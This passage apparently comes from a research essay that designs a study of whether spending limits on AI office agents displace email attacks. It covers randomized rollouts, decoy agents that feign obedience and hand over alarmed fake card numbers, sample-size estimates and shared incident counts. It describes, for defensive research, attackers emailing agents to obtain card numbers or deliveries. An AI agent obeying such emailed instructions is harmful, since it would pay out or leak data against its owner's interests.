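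Attackers may build their mailing lists by trade or language, so the developer could also vary the share of agents that get limits in each such group. It might protect none of the agents used by florists, half of those used by plumbers and nine-tenths of those used by joiners, assigning the shares to trades at random. A real study would need dozens of such groups. The developer would mainly compare unprotected agents across groups. If those in partly protected groups were attacked more often than those in groups with no protection, attackers had probably moved to them. If they were attacked less often, the benefits of protection had probably spread to them.

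Attackers who email everyone would make this comparison harder to interpret. Decoy agents could help by showing what attackers look for. A researcher could set up imitation office assistants with their own mailboxes and websites, and vary the reward that outsiders can see. One might mention a company card with a high limit, another a card with a £50 limit, and a third no card at all. If attackers avoided the decoys with a low limit or no card, visible limits would be deterring them. If they sent just as many emails but asked for deliveries instead of card numbers, they would be changing methods.

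Security companies already run decoy servers. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports on the first 48 hours of PHP attacks against one such network. The decoys recorded attempts from nine internet addresses, the earliest about 16 hours before the fix. One address sent 269 requests, so the number of attacks depends heavily on whether researchers count requests or addresses. These decoys were too simple for an attack to succeed, so they couldn't show what an attacker would have done after getting in.

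Zscaler's test agent, which had a payment tool but no real money, is closer to what the study would need. But Zscaler sent its agent to pages it had already found, whereas a decoy would wait for attackers to come to it. The decoy would have to obey convincingly enough to keep attackers interested, for example by handing over a fake card number that triggers an alarm when someone tries to use it. The researchers would also have to prevent the decoy from sending real money, exposing anyone's data or helping attack others.

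To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in attacks, researchers would need roughly 350 attacks on the richer decoys and 280 on the poorer ones. If each richer decoy attracted one attack a month, a one-year test would need only 30 of each kind. But these figures hold only if the attacks are independent. Fifty copies of the same email should count as one campaign, so the real study would probably have to be larger.

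The rollout and the decoys would not show whether attackers had left agents altogether. Researchers could find out only if developers, banks and email providers shared counts of attacks on agents, fraud against people, tampered software packages and break-ins through ordinary software. Chaiken and colleagues concluded that researchers can detect displacement if they have a good idea where offenders are going, but that otherwise the crimes may seem to disappear. The researchers should therefore list the likely destinations before the limits take effect.

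The shared counts should include failed attempts. An owner who loses £1 may not bother to report it, so limits could appear to reduce attacks when they only reduced complaints. Automatic records of refused payments and blocked deliveries would be more reliable than complaints, much as the clerks' missing money was in New York.

Even good counts of attacks don't show who carried them out, so a rise in attacks on unprotected agents might come from newcomers rather than thieves who had moved. Researchers could check whether payment accounts, internet addresses or distinctive wording from attacks before the limits reappear in attacks on new targets afterward. A match would be strong evidence of displacement, but failing to find one would prove little, because attackers can change all three.
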